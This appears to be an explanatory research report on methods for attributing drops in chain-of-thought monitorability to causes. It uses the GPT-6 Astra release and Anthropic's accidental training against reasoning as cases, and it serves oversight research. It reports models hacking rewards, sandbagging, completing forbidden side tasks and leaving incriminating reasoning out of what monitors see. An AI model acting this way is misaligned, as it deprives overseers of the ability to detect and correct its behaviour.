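# Finding the cause of a drop in chain-of-thought monitorability: which experiments can attribute it

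## What a drop in monitorability is and what it takes to explain one

Chain-of-thought monitorability is the degree to which an observer can tell what an AI model is doing from the reasoning it writes down. Reasoning models are large language models that write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action such as running a command. A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads the CoT, the actions or both and flags a property such as cheating. The developer can then block the flagged response or pass it to a person for review. For example, a model that states its intention to cheat in its CoT is more monitorable than one that leaves it out (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

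A newer model sometimes scores lower on monitorability than its predecessor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" for GPT-6 Astra in its model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. How a developer should respond to a drop depends on its cause. A developer can fairly easily remove a penalty on long reasoning from the next training run, but reversing a change of architecture is harder. If the drop came from a flaw in the test, the model doesn't need to be fixed.

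### Why the written reasoning tells a monitor anything

Developers train a reasoning model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts many tasks, a reward grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that earned high rewards. Often the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer, such as whether code passes its tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

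If the reward depends only on the final answer, training favours whatever reasoning helps the model reach a rewarded answer, whether or not that reasoning looks good. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the CoT may therefore contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the answer, such as an intent to misbehave. They cited models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a task.

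The paper gave two reasons why a CoT might be informative. The first is necessity. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all frontier models, information about a token passes through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed in a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, which people can read by default because the model was pretrained on human language. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often think out loud even on tasks they could have done silently. Propensity is the weaker reason, because a model could stop thinking out loud on those tasks and still be able to do them.

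Neither reason guarantees that the incriminating part of the reasoning will appear in the CoT. Korbak and colleagues granted that a CoT could hold only benign-looking steps while the rest happened inside the network, and that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Their main warning was that monitorability might depend on how developers happened to train models in 2025, and could disappear if that changed. Much larger amounts of RL could let the text drift from legible English. Developers could start to reward or penalise the CoT itself, or training pressure on the answers could also affect the reasoning. New architectures could let a model think in internal numerical states instead of words. They asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, which could mean going back to an earlier checkpoint (a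 saved state of the model from partway through training).

The present concern goes back to that paper. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, noted that OpenAI's chief scientist was among those who had signed the original warning. The first large measurement, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), had been reassuring. Scores rose early in two frontier RL runs and then changed little. OpenAI called these only two data points and did not rule out a decline at larger scale.

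### What goes into a score

OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, so it depends on both the model and the monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways monitoring can fail. The CoT may omit the relevant information, or it may include it in a form the monitor cannot follow. Omitting a step does not always reduce monitorability. If a model multiplying long numbers skips the line "2 × 2 = 4", a monitor that can compute 2 × 2 doesn't need that line.

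To measure monitorability, an evaluator also needs a set of tasks and a grader, which supplies the correct labels for scoring the monitor's verdicts. The score therefore depends on the model, the monitor, the tasks and the grader, and a change in any one of them alone can lower it. The model may write less. The evaluator may use a weaker monitor that understands less of the same transcripts, or add tasks on which every model scores badly. In OpenAI's suite, for example, a test of reasoning about sycophancy named Scruples had very low scores, while most of the other tests had high ones. The grader may also label honest work as cheating, so that a monitor that correctly judges the work honest is marked wrong.

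The usual score is g-mean². It has two ingredients. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of transcripts with the behaviour in question that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of transcripts without it that the monitor leaves alone. Then

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

The name comes from the geometric mean of two numbers, which is the square root of their product. Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of the cheating and clears 90 percent of the honest work. The score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. If the next model's CoT contains less evidence of cheating and the monitor catches only 60 percent, the score falls to 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

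A score of 0.54 can come from false alarms rather than a loss of detection. A monitor that still catches 80 percent of the misbehavior but clears only 67.5 percent of the honest work gets the same score. On this scale, a monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its TPR is 1 but its TNR is 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Grader errors also change the measured score. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 transcripts that contain real cheating and clears 90% of honest ones. If the grader wrongly labels 20 honest transcripts as cheating, the monitor clears 18 of them and flags 2. Its measured TPR falls from 0.80 to 82 out of 120, or about 0.68, and g-mean² falls from 0.72 to about 0.62, although the model and monitor behave as before.

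F1 is a more familiar score in machine learning than the product of these two rates, but it depends on how common cheating is, because it combines the TPR with precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) treats this as the decisive objection to F1, because how often a model misbehaves and how visible its misbehaviour is are separate properties. With the monitor from the example (0.80 and 0.90), F1 is 0.84 if the model cheats in half of its attempts and 0.59 if it cheats in a tenth, so a better-behaved model would look less transparent. The g-mean² is 0.72 in both cases. Rare misbehaviour does make g-mean² noisy, since the TPR then rests on a handful of cases. For two of the three kinds of evaluation in OpenAI's suite, Guan and colleagues report no score when there are fewer than three positives.

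The three kinds, which OpenAI introduced in 2025 with a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments, get their correct labels in different ways.

An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's input and tests whether the monitor can find the reason for the changed behaviour in the CoT. For example, the evaluator poses the same multiple-choice question many times, half of the time with a hint that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. If the model picks that answer more often with the hint than without it, the hint had an effect, and a good CoT should show it. However, no single transcript reveals whether the hint was decisive, and without a correction the monitor would lose points for not attributing to the hint answers that the model would have given anyway. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) gives a correction.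 Say the model gives the hinted answer 80 percent of the time with the hint and 20 percent without it. Then (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75, so three quarters of the hinted answers given with the hint are due to it. If the monitor flags 60 percent of those hinted answers, its corrected TPR is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The corrected TPR is capped at 1. The TNR is the geometric mean of the rates with and without the hint.

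A process evaluation uses tasks that have only a few valid routes to a solution, such as a math problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. Human experts list the routes beforehand, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.

In an outcome-property evaluation, the evaluator can reliably measure some property of the output, and the monitor predicts that property from the model's reasoning or actions. A typical example is a coding task with a trustworthy check for whether the model exploited its reward, where the monitor looks for signs that the model intended to. This kind of evaluation is the closest to what monitors do in practice. An intervention evaluation instead measures whether a model discloses what influenced its answer, and a model could get worse at that without getting better at hiding sabotage.

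### What it means to attribute a drop to a cause

Attributing a drop in monitorability to a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. For example, if a length penalty caused the drop, the score would have been higher had the developer trained the same model without the penalty. Nobody can observe the same training run both with and without the penalty, so an experimenter has to build a substitute for the run that did not happen.

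The best stand-in is a control run, which is identical to the training run under study except that the suspected cause is absent. More generally, an ablation removes or varies one component of training while keeping the rest fixed. For example, one could train at four strengths of a length penalty, with the zero-strength run as the control.

Yan and Hewitt ran a clean experiment of this type to test the effect of a badly specified reward. They trained two copies of the same base model on the same tasks with different rewards. In the coding task, one copy was rewarded when its program passed every test, and the other when its program passed some tests and failed at least one. They then gave both copies the same test questions and had a monitor read the CoTs. Across three base models and three tasks, the copies with the correct reward broke the intent of the task in 5 percent of cases on average,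 and the others in 87 percent. The monitor flagged only 18 percent of those violations, because the CoTs mostly still discussed the task as stated. Since the two copies differ only in the reward, the reward explains the violations. It is less clear whether the reward also explains a drop in monitorability, because on two of the three tasks the control copies never broke the intent, so there were no violations from which to measure a baseline. The experiment does show that a wrong reward, with no pressure on the CoT, is enough to produce misbehaviour that the CoT does not reveal.

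Comparisons without a control run are vulnerable to confounders. A confounder influences both the suspected cause and the outcome, so the two move together even if the first has no effect on the second. Suppose a developer builds a larger base model and adds a length penalty because each token is expensive to generate. The larger model may also do more of its reasoning internally, so monitorability could fall when the penalty is introduced even if the penalty has no effect on it.

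A mediator is a step on the path from cause to outcome. For example, a length penalty shortens the CoT, which leaves the monitor less to read, and OpenAI found that models which think for longer tend to be more monitorable. CoT length is therefore a mediator of the penalty's effect on monitorability. Comparing only models of equal size makes the estimate of that effect more accurate, because model size is a confounder. But comparing only transcripts of equal length removes much of the effect itself, and may lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the penalty did not cause the drop.

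Even two perfectly matched runs can differ by chance, because training involves random choices. One of Yan and Hewitt's models had an average g-mean² of 0.27 on the coding task over three repetitions, with a spread of 0.27. In its 2025 study of model size, OpenAI trained each model once, and noted that the medium-sized one was off the trend, possibly for that reason. Frontier developers are most likely to skip the repetition part of the design, because a single run is enormously expensive.

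### The candidate causes

Nine explanations for a lower score are in play.

- Direct CoT pressure: the developer computes reward or penalty from the content of the CoT, and the model learns to leave out whatever costs reward while its behaviour stays the same.
- Indirect CoT pressure: the reward depends only on outputs or actions, but the same parameters produce the reasoning, so training changes the CoT too.
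- A length penalty: longer reasoning costs the model reward, so it writes less.
- Greater no-CoT capability: the model can solve harder tasks without writing any reasoning, and fewer tasks force it to think on the page.
- Greater CoT controllability: the model has become better at following instructions about the form or content of its own CoT, which suggests that it could also keep telling steps out of it.
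- Architecture: a changed network design allows more steps of computation between one written token and the next.
- Training data: the texts or tasks in training teach a way of reasoning that reveals less.
- A weaker monitor relative to the model: the monitor stays the same while the reasoning it has to follow gets more difficult.
- Measurement error: the labels, the sample or the calculation are wrong, and the monitorability of the model has not changed.

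Some of these can mediate the effects of others. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats no-CoT capability and CoT controllability as imperfect proxies for monitorability and studies what changes them. Lower perplexity in the base model (meaning it predicts text better) and some architectural changes were associated with better reasoning without a CoT. RL and model-generated data could raise controllability. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. So an investigator who traces a drop to no-CoT capability has found a mediator, and still has to find out whether pretraining or architecture changed that capability.

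Korbak and colleagues count training for a shorter CoT as direct supervision of it, which is fair because the reward depends on the text. But a length penalty doesn't depend on what the text says, and a developer can impose one without grading the CoT's content. An experiment that removes content-based rewards but keeps the length penalty would miss the penalty's effect, which is a good reason to test the two separately.

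The same cause can also have opposite effects. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a typical test of controllability, in which a model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its CoT. In that work, from March 2026, RLVR reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten, whereas OpenAI's study of November 2026 lists RL among the things that can increase it. The effects of training data vary too. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list synthetic documents among the things that can weaken the link between a model's CoT and its behaviour, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can improve monitorability, but that the gain depends strongly on the training data. Attributing a drop to RL therefore explains little without specifying which rewards and tasks were used.

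Measurement error has already produced one false alarm. In OpenAI's evaluation of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, g-mean² appeared to fall late in a frontier RL run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging. Many of the answers counted as sandbagging were ordinary mistakes, so the monitor was penalized for not flagging them as deliberate. Under a stricter rule for which problems to include, too few remained from about step 600 onward to report a score.

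## What comparisons between released models can show

The easiest way to look for the cause of a drop in monitorability is to compare models that developers have already trained. GPT-6 Astra allows an unusually detailed comparison because OpenAI published its monitorability scores next to those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when it released the model on September 3, 2026. Astra's scores were lower, and people inside and outside the company soon disagreed about why.

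### The GPT-6 Astra results

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the drop among the main facts about the launch. According to the company, Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its CoT and has more control over what it writes there. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements. OpenAI ran its 2025 suite plus three newer environments, using Sol as the monitor with three views of each transcript. A CoT-only monitor saw the task and the reasoning. An action-only monitor saw the outputs and tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software) but no reasoning. A full-context monitor saw everything.

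Averaged over the evaluations, Astra's CoT-only score was lower than Sol's at most CoT lengths, and the gap narrowed as the CoTs got longer. Its full-context score was also lower at most output lengths, but its action-only score was higher. The higher action-only score is partly good news, because in two environments Astra's final answers were more open about what had influenced them. But in ShadeArena, where the model has to complete a forbidden side task alongside its normal work, Astra scored higher because it hid the violation more clumsily.

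OpenAI traced most of the CoT-only gap to shorter CoTs, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more CoTs that were empty or nearly empty. At medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, Astra had much shorter CoTs than Sol and lower scores in almost every environment.

Comparing CoTs of similar length changes the results. Among longer CoTs, the gap largely closed in ShadeArena, Impossible Coding Tasks and a health test called Missing Evidence, but it remained in Destructive Actions and a second health test, Patient Opinion. In Patient Opinion, the evaluator's change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Astra scored slightly higher than Sol at long lengths in two environments, which OpenAI didn't count as an improvement. One result rested on few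 positive cases and on disagreements between the monitor and the grader. In the other, the monitor had misclassified some of Sol's honest coding work as cheating.

Impossible Coding Tasks was also the only one of the three tests where Astra did worse at short matched lengths. Most of that gap came from the monitor's threshold for labeling behavior suspicious, and some came from Astra's wording. Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. OpenAI found Astra's wording consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning but did not take it as proof of deliberate concealment.

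Comparing the models at the same effort setting gives the total difference between them. Comparing them at the same CoT length removes the part mediated by length. Together, the two comparisons indicate that most of Astra's drop comes from shorter CoTs, but they do not establish why the CoTs are shorter. The cause could be a length penalty, a better ability to solve tasks without writing, or training data full of terse reasoning. Matching on length also has a selection problem. Astra usually writes less than Sol, so the cases in which it writes as much probably come from higher effort settings or from tasks it finds harder. The matched transcripts may therefore differ in more than the model that wrote them.

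OpenAI found a larger change in CoT controllability. It used CoT-Control, a set of over 13,000 tasks that pair a benchmark question with an instruction about the CoT, such as alternating between upper and lower case. Longer CoTs are harder to control, so OpenAI compared models on CoTs of similar length. For CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also found a large increase, from 48 percent for Sol to 93 percent for Astra. It described Astra's reasoning as generally understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

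High controllability does not by itself make a model less monitorable, because a model that can follow instructions about its CoT may still write candidly without such instructions. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to write down.

### The dispute over the cause

Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, works on monitorability at OpenAI. He attributed the drop to "a jump in intelligence" and said that neither direct optimization pressure on the CoT nor architecture was responsible. He later added that Astra's controllability had risen during RL, which had not happened with earlier models, and that controllability was strongly correlated with no-CoT capability across a few generations of models.

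In the system card, OpenAI said more narrowly that it was "fairly confident" there was no significant direct grading of the CoT, and "quite confident" that architectural changes did not explain the difference. Both statements are about the rise in controllability, whose causes OpenAI was still investigating. Applying them to the drop in monitorability assumes that the two changes share a cause. It is also unclear whether "direct CoT grading" includes a length penalty, which Korbak's 2025 paper counts as direct supervision.

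Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a more mixed account in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026). He named three factors:

- Reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people, other AIs and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between the text they train on and the reasoning they want to leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
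- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

The last two factors fit Korbak's explanation. The first is a form of indirect CoT pressure that comes from how developers train and use models. A developer might recover some monitorability by separating reasoning from communication more strictly if the first factor accounts for much of the drop, but this would help little if greater capability accounts for nearly all of it.

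The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that capability explains a large part of the drop but argued that it can't explain all of it. He wrote that the decline was too large for the trend and that, as far as he could tell, nobody had predicted it. He also pointed out that RL reduced controllability in OpenAI's work from March 2026, whereas controllability increased during RL in Astra. He suggested other possible causes, including accidental pressure on the CoT and pretraining data that now contains many examples of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

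The reversal is probably his best evidence that something besides a steady gain in capability changed. It isn't conclusive, because RL might be able to strengthen a model's control over its CoT only once the base model is good enough at it. The same RL recipe would then lower controllability in a weaker model and raise it in a stronger one.

Mowshowitz also thought the declines seemed concentrated in evaluations where the reasoning could be held against the model, such as destructive actions, ShadeArena and the health questions. This would fit a model that has learned to leave out incriminating thoughts. However, the gaps in ShadeArena and Missing Evidence largely close among longer CoTs, so brevity explains much of the difference there. Destructive Actions and Patient Opinion fit his reading better.

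### Recurrent depth

The architectural change suspected of reducing monitorability is recurrent depth, which is used in looped transformers. A looped transformer runs each token through some of its layers several times, instead of once, before producing the next token. It can therefore carry out more sequential steps without writing anything down, which weakens the necessity argument.

Amir Efrati of The Information reported that Astra uses the technique, citing a person who knew about its development. The report alarmed many safety researchers, some of whom feared that Astra now did much of its thinking in internal states. About four hours later, Pachocki replied that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, then described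 the change as only a minor increase in the number of unseen steps the model can take.

Pachocki's statement makes it unlikely that Astra does most of its reasoning in loops. It is less useful for explaining the difference between Astra and Sol, because it compares both with GPT-4. If Sol counts as one of the "present frontier models", each of the two has between half and twice the depth of GPT-4. Astra could then have anywhere from a quarter of Sol's depth to four times as much. Even someone who knew the exact ratio would still need to know how much a given increase in depth reduces monitorability. OpenAI can measure this by training models that differ only in depth, but outsiders have to rely on its word that the effect was small.

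### Why two releases cannot identify a cause

The two models differed in many ways besides depth. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading during RL. It also used new methods to train the model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) and added new protections for teenage users in post-training. Any of these changes could affect what a model writes in its CoT, and OpenAI may have made others that it had no reason to advertise.

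A simple model shows why this matters. Let ΔM be the change in the monitorability score between two releases. Let Δx₁ to Δx₉ be the changes in the nine candidate causes from the previous section, and β₁ to β₉ the effect of one unit of each. If the effects simply add up, then

ΔM = β₁Δx₁ + β₂Δx₂ + … + β₉Δx₉ + e,

where e is chance variation. A comparison of two releases supplies one number, ΔM, and leaves nine unknown effects. Suppose the score fell by 0.10. Greater no-CoT capability could account for the whole drop. It could also account for 0.04 and a length penalty for 0.06. Or the two could have cost 0.15 between them while better training data gave back 0.05. All of these fit the observation equally well, and testing the two models on more transcripts would only measure the 0.10 more precisely.

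Attribution is harder than the equation suggests, because the effects may not be additive. A length penalty may reduce monitorability only slightly in a model that needs its CoT, but a lot in one that can manage without it. The equation then needs extra terms for combinations of causes, while comparing two releases still gives only one measured difference.

The comparison can also rule out some explanations. OpenAI gave the same monitor both models' transcripts, so a switch to a weaker monitor can't explain the drop. The monitor was Sol itself, though, so it may have found Sol's transcripts easier to read. OpenAI also found short and empty CoTs from Astra, which would not fit an explanation in which Astra's CoTs stayed as long as before and only became harder to understand.

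### What a trend across releases adds

Ten released models give nine differences, in principle enough to estimate nine effects if the effects are additive and chance variation is negligible. But the causes would also have to vary independently, and across successive releases from one developer they tend not to. If base models get better while developers do more RL and train on more tasks involving tools, all three rise together, and anything that falls over the same period will correlate with each of them. The correlation that Korbak reported between controllability and no-CoT capability has this weakness, because one would expect it whether no-CoT capability drives controllability or something else in training increases both.

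A trend can also show how surprising the latest model is, which is how Mowshowitz used it. The answer depends on the scale, though, and three models are too few to establish which scale is right. In percentage points, Astra looks like a sharp break, because controllability in the 750 to 1,250 token band rose by 14.4 points from GPT-5.5 Thinking to Sol and by 44.8 from Sol to Astra. Statisticians often use odds instead, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, because percentages near zero have little room to change. The odds were about 0.017 for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 0.19 for Sol and 1.56 for Astra. They grew elevenfold in the first step and eightfold in the second, so on this scale Astra continues the trend.

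Besides controllability, Mowshowitz cites UK AISI's estimate that Astra's no-CoT capability is several times Sol's, a larger rise than he expected from Astra's general capabilities. His real disagreement with Korbak may be over what "intelligence" means. If it means no-CoT capability, then Astra did make a jump, and the drop in monitorability follows fairly naturally. If it means general capability, the jump in no-CoT capability itself needs explaining, and recurrent depth or a change in pretraining is again a possible cause.

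Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is more informative than comparing releases, because the base model and the architecture stay the same. For example, Astra's controllability rose over the course of RL, so at least part of the change happened during that stage. This greatly narrows the possible direct causes, but RL still combines many of them, including the rewards, the tasks and any length penalty. Earlier models did not show the same rise, so either the RL was different this time or it acted on a different kind of base model.

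### Anthropic's accidental exposure of the CoT

An accident at Anthropic comes closer to an experiment. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let reward code read the CoT in about 8 percent of the RL episodes (attempts at a task) used for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which score the quality of a response. The error occurred only in graphical-interface tasks, office work and a small set of science and maths problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

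This wasn't the only such incident. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation described an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected less than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In August, Anthropic published new estimates. Writing as thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quoted the share of training episodes in which the CoT had leaked into the reward calculation:

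| Model | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the 8 percent from April, perhaps because it counts only episodes that Anthropic later trained on. According to Mowshowitz, the shares are lower bounds, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had found more leaks after believing that nearly all were fixed.

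In a natural experiment, an accident or outside event introduces the suspected cause in some cases and not others, for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Anthropic's error partly fits this definition, since nobody exposed a model's CoT because of how monitorable it was. But it is hard to find a comparison group.

Released models can also be compared by how much exposure they had. If exposure makes a CoT less monitorable, Mythos Preview, the most exposed model, should show the largest drop in monitorability. In one Anthropic test, models try to complete a secret side task without revealing it. Among transcripts with long CoTs, the success rate rose from about 0 percent for earlier models to about 3.8 percent for Mythos Preview. A second test of the same kind showed no clear change. But Anthropic also reported that capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than between earlier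 releases, so this comparison has the same problem as the one with Astra and Sol.

In April, Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. By August, according to thezvi's paraphrase, the company believed that exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview, although it saw no evidence that the CoT had become less faithful. Exposure may well have done this damage, but the rise to 3.8 percent can't establish that it did.

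Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 are a better pair to compare. The exposed share fell from 5.1 to 2.7 percent between them, while their capabilities seem to have stayed closer together. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. If exposure reduces monitorability, Mythos 5 should be more monitorable. The comparison is still imperfect, because both models had some exposure and Anthropic made other changes to training. Early in the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic also used transcripts from older models, which had learned from still older ones. Redwood Research warned that a model trained on such transcripts could pick up some of their obfuscation.

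A comparison within one model avoids several of these problems. The April error affected office tasks but not most other areas, so an evaluator could test whether monitorability fell more on office tasks than on coding tasks, for example. Because monitorability may differ between the two kinds of task even without the error, the evaluator should compare changes from an earlier model that had no exposure in either area. If the score fell by 0.15 on office tasks (from 0.70 to 0.55) and by 0.07 on coding tasks (from 0.75 to 0.68), the estimated effect of exposure would be the additional drop of 0.08. This method, called difference in differences, assumes that both scores would have changed by the same amount without the error.

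The method also assumes that the effect stays in the exposed areas, which is doubtful. Anthropic warned that supervising CoTs in training could affect evaluations on very different tasks. If a model learned on office tasks to write more guardedly everywhere, its coding score would fall too, and the method would underestimate the damage. A clear additional drop in the exposed areas would therefore be good evidence of an effect, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that exposure is harmless.

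The share of exposed episodes is also a poor measure of pressure. A grading program that receives the CoT along with the answer may ignore it, while a preference model might penalise an unpleasant thought in every episode it sees. Redwood Research proposed changing only the CoT in a stored transcript and checking whether the reward changes. If it does, the CoT was affecting the reward. This test can reveal whether a run had direct CoT pressure, which an investigator should establish before asking how much damage the pressure did.

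Redwood also suggested inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code. With 8 percent of episodes exposed, the chance that none of the 100 contains a CoT is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. At the 0.2 percent estimated for Opus 4.6, the chance is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 percent. This quick audit would have caught the large leak but probably missed the small one, which is a reason to ask how a developer checked before accepting its statement that nothing in training graded the CoT.

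Comparisons between companies don't isolate the effect of exposure either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into the CoT than OpenAI's models do, largely because training has in effect optimised against the CoT. But he did not think accidental exposure was the main cause. Claude models sometimes think in their visible output, which developers do reward or penalise, and he suspected that habits learned there carry over to the CoT. If so, preventing all accidental exposure would leave most of the difference in place.

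### What outsiders know about training

OpenAI has published little about Astra's training. In the system card's section on data and training, it wrote that it used diverse, filtered datasets and taught the model to reason through RL. The section doesn't specify the reward terms, the mix of tasks or whether training included a length penalty. Outsiders therefore lack most of the Δx terms in the equation above, as well as the effects. Even with scores for a hundred releases, they couldn't estimate the effect of a length penalty without knowing which models were trained with one.

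Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have published more. DeepSeek described four stages of post-training for its R1 model. It first trained the model on long CoTs that it had selected and edited for readability. In the RL stage that followed, it rewarded correct answers and CoTs that stayed in one language. It then filtered out CoTs with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code before another round of supervised training. In the last stage, a reward model scored the CoT and the answer together for harmlessness. DeepSeek therefore applied several kinds of direct CoT pressure to R1, some aimed at readability and one at content.

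Other developers used different recipes. MiniMax trained the CoT of its M1 model against a reward model that turned out to favour length, and had to recalibrate it when M1 exploited this. Moonshot AI penalised length so heavily in Kimi K2 that the model's reasoning is at most a paragraph long. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed CoTs that showed guesswork or contradicted the final answer, but did not specify whether the later preference training took the CoT into account. This is also unclear for Nvidia's Llama Nemotron. Zhipu AI combined three separately trained expert models into GLM-4.5, but did not make clear what pressure it put on the CoT in each.

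These disclosures let outsiders tell which possible causes were present in a given model. The models still aren't comparable, because R1, M1 and Kimi K2 also differ in their base models, their data and nearly everything else. The main advantage of these models is that researchers can continue training one of them in two versions that differ in a single respect, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with Astra.

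## Swapping the monitor

Of the experiments that can narrow down the cause of a drop, a monitor swap takes the fewest resources and needs no training. The evaluator stores transcripts from the old and new models and has a second monitor score the same text. If the drop mostly disappears under a better monitor, the original monitor had become too weak for the new model. If the drop remains, the cause is more likely to be something that changed the text.

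### The crossed design

Rescoring only the new model's transcripts would reveal little, because a stronger monitor usually scores higher on any model. The evaluator needs a crossed design, in which every monitor reads every model:

1. Run both models on the same tasks, store the complete transcripts and settle the correct labels.
2. Choose at least two monitors of clearly different strength, including the one that showed the drop.
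3. Give the monitors the same instructions and the same view of each transcript, and set their flagging thresholds by the same rule.
4. Compute g-mean² for each combination of model and monitor.
5. Calculate each monitor's drop from the old model to the new one, then subtract the strong monitor's drop from the weak monitor's.

Suppose the weak monitor's score falls from 0.72 to 0.54. The strong monitor could then give either of these results:

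| Monitor | Old model | New model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Strong, case A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Strong, case B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In case A, the difference between the drops is 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.16. Most of the information is still in the new model's text but the weak monitor misses it, so the developer can recover most of the loss by using a stronger monitor. In case B, the difference is 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02. The strong monitor loses about as much as the weak one, so the text probably contains less of the information.

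In case B, both monitors kept exactly 75 percent of their earlier score. The strong one lost more points only because its earlier score was higher, so the minus sign is meaningless. In case A, the strong monitor kept 97.5 percent, so the two monitors differ whether the evaluator subtracts the scores or divides them.

The difference between the drops could also be due to chance. With 200 cheating and 200 honest transcripts from each model, its standard error is roughly 0.06 if all the errors are independent, so a difference of 0.16 would be hard to explain as noise. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 0.12, and 0.16 could easily be noise. The true standard error is often somewhat smaller, because a batch of transcripts that is unusually hard for one monitor tends to be hard for the other too.

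OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra used only one monitor, Sol, to read both models' transcripts. Using a stronger monitor could show how much evidence remains in the compressed wording that UK AISI noticed in Astra's CoTs, but it wouldn't help with the empty CoTs.

### Keeping thresholds comparable

Two monitors can differ in how readily they raise an alarm as well as in how much they understand. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight monitors look for reasoning errors in the same 237 solutions to hard physics questions. Three frontier models had written the solutions, and the errors were their own ordinary mistakes. The monitors saw the question and the numbered steps but no reference answer. Five of them show the spread, with g-mean² calculated from the published rates:

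| Monitor | Share flagged | TPR | TNR | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 35% | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54% | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

On identical text, the score ranges from 0.08 to 0.70 across monitors, a difference far larger than the drops to be explained. Kimi K3 and Llama get the same score, but Kimi misses most errors while Llama raises many false alarms. If a new model described everything in more innocent terms, a monitor like Kimi would miss even more errors, but one like Llama might score higher because it would flag less honest work. Their scores would then change differently even though neither monitor was better at interpreting the text.

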